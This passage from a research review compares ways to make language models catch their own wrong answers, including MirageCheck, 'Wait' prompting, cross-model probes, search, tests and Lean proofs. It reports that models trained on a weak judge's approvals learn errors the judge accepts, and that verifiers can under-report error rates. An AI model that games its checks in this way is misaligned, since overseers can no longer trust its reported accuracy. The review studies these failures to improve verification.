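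With reference answers as the reward, the same procedure raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points on a test of 500 problems (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' verdicts are probably why that model failed to improve in the other runs. The 0.5-billion-parameter model showed no clear gain even with reference answers, so for that model only the sharp drops in accuracy under weak judges are evidence that the judges did harm. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start usually ended up accepting fewer wrong ones, although three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families still differed widely.

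Training on approvals can also look more successful than it is. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger model's accuracy had risen by 23 points when it sampled its answers at random, but by only 3.5 points, which could be chance, when it always chose the most probable token. The training had mostly taught the model to give its most likely answer more often. On questions where that answer is wrong, the same change would turn an occasional error into a consistent one, which later checks are worse at catching.

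The gains in *Self-Verified Distillation*, described earlier, show that training on self-approved solutions can still help. Its model, Qwen3 4B, is a much stronger solver than Wang's models, so it had more right solutions to select. It also trained on solutions it had already written and filtered, whereas Wang's models kept adjusting their solutions to the judge's scores and so had many chances to find errors the judge would accept. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations, but the calculation above suggests that both matter. A few rounds of training can help a model if the check approves right answers more often than the model's usual errors, but that benefit can disappear if training continues against the same check.

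## What helps a model reject its own false answers?

A remedy should be judged by both the share of wrong answers it catches (1 − F) and the share of right answers it loses (1 − T), because a verifier that rejects every answer catches every false one but is useless. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a stricter prompt lowers these rates to 60% and 40%. The new prompt catches 20 more of every hundred wrong answers, but T/F is still 1.5, so the verifier accepts fewer answers and those it accepts are no more reliable than before.

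It also matters whether the remedy adds information that the generator lacked. Rechecking the answer may be enough to catch a slip, but a missing fact has to come from outside the generator.

A developer can't obtain either number from the verifier's own verdicts. Rajput and colleagues showed this with a cascade, in which a small model answers first and a verifier sends the answers it rejects to a stronger model. They repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on corrections to its rejected answers, with GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Throughout training, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong according to the verifier. According to reference answers, 14% to 32% were wrong, compared with about 13% when the model received no extra training. This was a single training run, so the exact values may vary, but the gap between the verifier's error rate and the reference-based one is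 too large to dismiss.

### Asking what separates two answers

Jin and colleagues designed a procedure called MirageCheck for their medical vision-language models. It uses the same model throughout and applies only to answers that the ordinary check has accepted, so it can only withdraw approvals.

Suppose the question is which lung contains a dense patch, and the model has answered "left lung" and approved that answer. MirageCheck then takes three steps:

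1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time says "right lung". A separate call, which doesn't see the image, turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side of the image the patch is on.
2. **Measure.** A new call receives the image and the neutral question but neither answer. It reports that the patch is on the right side of the image.
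3. **Bind.** Another call sees this report and the two answers in random order, without the image and without knowing which answer came first. It picks the answer that the report supports. The approval stands only if that is the original one.

Chest X-rays normally show the patient's left lung on the right side of the image, so the approval should stand here. A model that didn't account for this convention would withdraw the approval, even though the measurement was correct. The procedure can also fail if both answers are wrong, because its last step only chooses between them.

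The second answer only determines what to look for and doesn't count as a vote. This matters because these models usually repeat their errors when they answer again. On two of the datasets, counting the second answer as a vote left the accuracy of the selected answers at 63.0%, while using the recorded observation to help select them raised it to 64.3%.

The table compares MirageCheck with the ordinary check and with Self-Grounded Verification, in which the model first describes the image. Self-Grounded Verification is the strongest rival method in which the model forms its evidence before seeing the candidate answer. The rates are averages over the six models, and the rates for right answers are calculated from the published balanced accuracy.

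| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | T/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 71% | 81% | 1.15 |
| Self-Grounded Verification | 59% | 74% | 1.25 |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 64% | 1.44 |

MirageCheck lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with Self-Grounded Verification. The paper's averages by dataset show a larger drop, from 59% to 40%. But MirageCheck also rejected more than a third of the right answers. If 41% of the candidates are right, as in the sample of 6,000 mentioned earlier, about half of the answers that pass MirageCheck are still wrong.

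False acceptance drops partly because MirageCheck is stricter. Under the bell-curve model, an ordinary check strict enough to accept only 45% of wrong answers would accept about 58% of right ones. MirageCheck accepts 64% of right answers, so it does separate right from wrong better, but the improvement is smaller than the drop in false acceptance suggests.

Jin and colleagues tested two methods that strengthen the image's influence on the model's output. Both lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 9 or 10 points, but they also lowered the acceptance of right ones by 10 or 11, so neither helped the model distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

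MirageCheck's results also varied between datasets. On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, it withdrew about 45% of the false approvals and 43% of the true ones, which is hardly better than withdrawing approvals at random. On PMC-VQA, it withdrew 44% of the false approvals and 19% of the true ones.

On PMC-VQA, MirageCheck lowered false acceptance from 72% to 40%, whereas withdrawing approval whenever one fresh answer disagreed lowered it only to 65%. Most of the errors MirageCheck caught must therefore be ones that a single fresh answer would have repeated. But the Contrast step, as described, starts from two different answers, so it is unclear where the rival answer came from in those cases. The full procedure makes about nine model calls per answer, and some of these may produce rivals that a single call doesn't.

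All three steps seem to contribute. On a subset of another dataset, false acceptance was 53% with the full procedure, 72% without Contrast, and 69% without either Measure or Bind. Hiding the answers from the observer had a smaller effect; showing both answers during the measurement raised false acceptance by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.6).

Before building MirageCheck, Jin and colleagues tried a simpler test. When a fresh answer disagreed with an accepted one, the model measured the smallest visual difference between them, and a fixed rule determined which answer the measurement supported. The test caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers (2,809) but also revoked 12.1% of the correct ones (1,064). This would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from about 43% to 46%.

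### Separate questions about a draft

A model can check its answer by breaking it into narrower questions. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala and colleagues had a model write a draft, plan questions about the facts in it, answer them, and revise the draft. In the "factored" version, the model answers each question in a separate context that leaves out the draft, so the draft can't influence the answer. For example, if a draft claims that Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes, the model might generate the question "How many Nobel Prizes did Marie Curie win?" If it correctly answers two, it can fix the draft.

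This can help when the model has the right fact but didn't use it in the draft, though not when the model repeats the same error every time it is asked.

Jin and colleagues point out that Chain-of-Verification differs from MirageCheck in two ways. Its questions don't have to distinguish the answer from a rival, so the model may check details that would be the same whether the answer is right or wrong. The model also uses the replies to revise its answer, but no rule requires the final result to follow from them. In MirageCheck, the measurement determines whether the approval stands.

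### A word that prompts doubt

A much simpler remedy is to add the word "Wait" after the error. Tsui tested this by placing an error in a model's reply, appending the word, and letting the model continue. The table shows how often 14 open-weight models without reasoning training then reached the right answer. The last column shows how often they did so when the same error appeared in the user's message.

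| Tasks | No addition | "However" | "But" | "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial tasks | 50% | 90% | 92% | 96% | 91% |
| School mathematics | 18% | 60% | 61% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder mathematics | 20% | 44% | 43% | 50% | 62% |

"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, but on the harder problems, half of the replies still ended with a wrong answer.

"Wait" brought some ordinary models close to their reasoning counterparts. Averaged over the three datasets, it raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 57% to 90%, compared with 91% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

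Every item in the benchmark contained an error, so the experiment can't show how many right answers the word would spoil. In normal use, a developer doesn't know which answers are wrong and has to add the word to all of them. If a share a of the answers is right, the word raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × share of wrong answers repaired > a × share of right answers spoiled

If a model gets 90% of answers right and the word "Wait" repairs 60% of the wrong ones, the word does more harm than good when it spoils more than 6.7% of the right ones. This is a real risk, since Krishna's instruction to re-examine an answer turned many more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Krishna used a different prompt and a much older model, though, so we can't infer the rate for "Wait" from that result.

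The word "Wait" can't supply missing knowledge, because it is the same for every question. It can only make the model more likely to use what it already knows. Three small models corrected only 4% to 11% of their own errors when Tsui moved those errors into the user's message. If "Wait" only makes a model correct its own errors as often as it corrects the same errors in a user's message, roughly nine in ten would remain.

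Models can also be trained to check themselves. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%.

### A second model

A second model has knowledge from its own training, so it may reject an error that the generator would repeat. Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors, so it has a chance to catch most of them. However, strong models tend to share more of their remaining errors. A second model can also approve a wrong answer that it wouldn't have given itself.

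Tan and colleagues turned this small overlap into a detector, the cross-model probe. They give the question and the generator's answer to a second model and record its internal activations at the end of the answer. One small classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, converts these activations into an error score, and another does the same with the generator's activations. The final score is

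score = (1 − λ) × score from the generator + λ × score from the second model

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is set to the value that works best on a separate set of labelled answers. The second model never has to output a verdict.

For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ's science questions, the cross-model probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. With a cut-off that accepts 80% of right answers, it would accept about 23% of these errors, compared with 38% for the single-model probe and the 65% estimated earlier for the self-check. The AUROC rose for all four generators on both datasets, by 0.01 to 0.08.

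These results seem to conflict with Jain's, in which a weaker verifier from another model family was slightly worse at choosing answers than the generator itself. Tan and colleagues found that even a second model with 3 billion parameters could help.

The difference may come from how the two studies use the second opinion. Tan and colleagues tested four second models on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, whose own probe scored 0.825.

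| Second model | Its probe alone | Combined score | Weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

Each small model alone was slightly worse than the generator's own probe, but combining the two worked better than either. Jain's weaker verifier replaced the generator's judgment, so nothing offset its mistakes. A weaker model can therefore help when added to the generator's own probe, if there is labelled data to set its weight. Size also seems to matter more than family, since in the table the large models improved the combined score by about 0.03 over the small ones, while changing the family added about 0.01.

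A strong outside verifier can also work well without a probe. When Rajput and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a verifier on harder mathematics problems, it caught about 95% of errors and rejected 15% of right answers, which gives a T/F of about 17. At those rates, the share of right answers would rise from 61% before the check to about 96% among those accepted.

This method requires GPT-4.1 to read every answer. In a cascade, it would also have to answer the 46% of questions on which it rejected the cheap model's answer, which removes much of the saving. No stronger verifier exists for the strongest model, so its developer has to rely on one of similar ability that makes different errors.

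### Reading the model's activations

A model's yes-or-no verdict on its own answer discards information that a probe of its internal activations might recover. But a probe trained to predict those verdicts, like the one Kumaran and colleagues used on Gemma, learns to predict the mistaken verdicts too. To catch errors the model would approve, a probe has to be trained on answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

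When Tan and colleagues trained their single-model probe on trivia and tested it on the science questions, the share of Llama's self-consistent errors that it missed rose from about 38% to about 49%. The probe therefore learned something general about errors, but part of its advantage depended on having labels for the same kind of question.

Labels are expensive to collect for the models where they would help most. If a model is right 95% of the time, a developer has to grade about 20,000 answers to collect 1,000 errors. In research mathematics or medicine, experts have to do the grading. The developer also needs access to the model's activations, which commercial interfaces generally don't provide.

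Kumaran and colleagues also suggest that a system could try to correct an answer only when the model's activations indicate that it has the knowledge to do better. This signal was weak for Gemma's own trivia errors (an AUROC of 0.61), but stronger for wrong answers from GPT-4o (0.81 to 0.86) and for Gemma's errors on neutral sentence pairs (0.86). The activation directions that predicted success on trivia were almost unrelated to those that predicted success on sentence pairs, so a developer would probably have to train a new probe for each task.

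Researchers can also alter a model's activations directly. Tsui computed the average difference between a model's activations when an error was in its own reply and when the same error was in the user's message. Subtracting this difference while Llama 3.1 8B processed its own reply raised the correction rate on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, and subtracting a larger multiple raised it to 31.4%. A random change of the same size as the first subtraction had no effect.

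Like the experiment with "Wait", this one used only wrong answers, so a higher correction rate could partly reflect a greater tendency to change any answer. When Hu altered activations in models that could see other models' answers, harmful and beneficial changes of answer rose or fell together. No one has yet measured the effect of this experiment's method on right answers.

### Search

Searching a database of court decisions for Varghese v. China Southern Airlines provides outside evidence of whether the case exists, while asking the model again only tests what it has stored. A verifier could also have looked up Larry Guth's paper and found that it doesn't contain the theorem ChatGPT attributed to it.

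Krumdick and colleagues gave judges an expert's answer, which is close to a best case for search. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, this raised its κ from 0.16 to 0.81. A real search has to find such an answer first, and it may return pages that repeat a common misconception. A model that learned the misconception from similar pages has little basis for rejecting them.

Even after a search finds the fact that decides whether an answer is correct, the verifier has to apply it. The models that Jin and colleagues tested often failed to apply the coordinates they received. A search also doesn't check whether the source is right or whether it answers the question.

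### Running code

A program can carry out a check that a language model might only describe. In the earlier problem about two people choosing from the first six primes, a few lines of code could list all 36 pairs and count 26 with an even sum. That count would show that GPT-4o's answer of 25/36, which Qwen2.5 72B approved after reading the argument, was wrong.

The result can still be wrong if the program is wrong. If the model misread the problem and wrote a program in which the two people choose different primes, it would correctly compute 2/3, but for the wrong question. A model that writes both the solution and the check can make the same mistake in each.

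Tests of a program cover only the inputs that someone chose to try. The rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year gives the right result for 2000, 2023 and 2024. It fails for 1900, and for three years in every 400 overall. If a program fails on a share r of possible inputs, the chance that it passes k random tests is

(1 − r)ᵏ

For the leap-year rule, r is 0.0075, so the faulty program passes ten random tests about 93% of the time. Even with 400 tests, it passes about 5% of the time. Testing the century years would catch the fault, but whoever writes the tests has to think of including them.

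Iyengar found that tests catch a smaller share of wrong programs when the generator is stronger. Unlike a lenient language model, though, a correct test rarely rejects a right answer, since a correct program passes it unless the program runs out of time or memory. A faulty test can reject any number of correct programs.

### Formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean rejects invalid steps however persuasively a model writes, so it almost never accepts an invalid proof of the statement as written. Jain argues for external checks of this kind.

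The formal statement can still differ from what its author intended. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A model could therefore give a valid Lean proof that a − b can be zero when a and b differ, which is false in ordinary arithmetic.

Aletheia's attempts at the Erdős problems included 50 proofs that were technically correct but missed the intended question. They were written in ordinary language, but formal versions with the same misreading could have passed Lean. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, although that is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

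Formal checking also screens out some correct answers. A model may find a valid argument in ordinary language but fail to translate it into Lean, so the checker can't confirm it. How often this happens depends on the model and on how much of the relevant mathematics is already in Lean's library.

### The remedies compared

In the table, the figures for MirageCheck, outside verifiers and activation probes are shares of all wrong or all right answers, but those for Jin and colleagues' simpler probe are shares of only the answers the ordinary check had accepted.

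| Remedy | New information | Errors caught | Right answers lost | Setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirageCheck | None from outside, but a narrower question about the image | 55% (ordinary check: 29%) | 36% (ordinary check: 19%) | Six open-weight models, medical images |
| Simpler visual probe | Same as MirageCheck | 23.9% of false acceptances | 12.1% of true acceptances | Same models and images |
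| Appending "Wait" | None | 50% to 96% repaired (without it: 18% to 50%) | Not measured | 14 open-weight models, errors placed in their replies |
| Probe on the generator's activations | Labelled answers | About 62% of self-consistent errors | 20%, set by the cut-off | Llama 3.1 8B, science questions |
| Cross-model probe | Labelled answers and a second model's knowledge | About 77% of self-consistent errors | 20%, set by the cut-off | Same model and questions |
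| Stronger outside verifier | A second model's knowledge | About 95% | About 15% | GPT-4.1 checking Qwen2.5 7B, harder mathematics |
| Search | Facts from a source | κ rose from 0.16 to 0.81 with an expert's answer | Included in κ | GPT-4o, mostly finance questions it had got wrong |
| Running tests | The program's actual behaviour | Errors that affect the tested inputs | Few, if the tests are correct | Programming problems |
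| Formal proof checker | A mechanical check of every step | Practically all invalid proofs of the formal statement | Valid arguments that the model can't formalise | Mathematics written in Lean |
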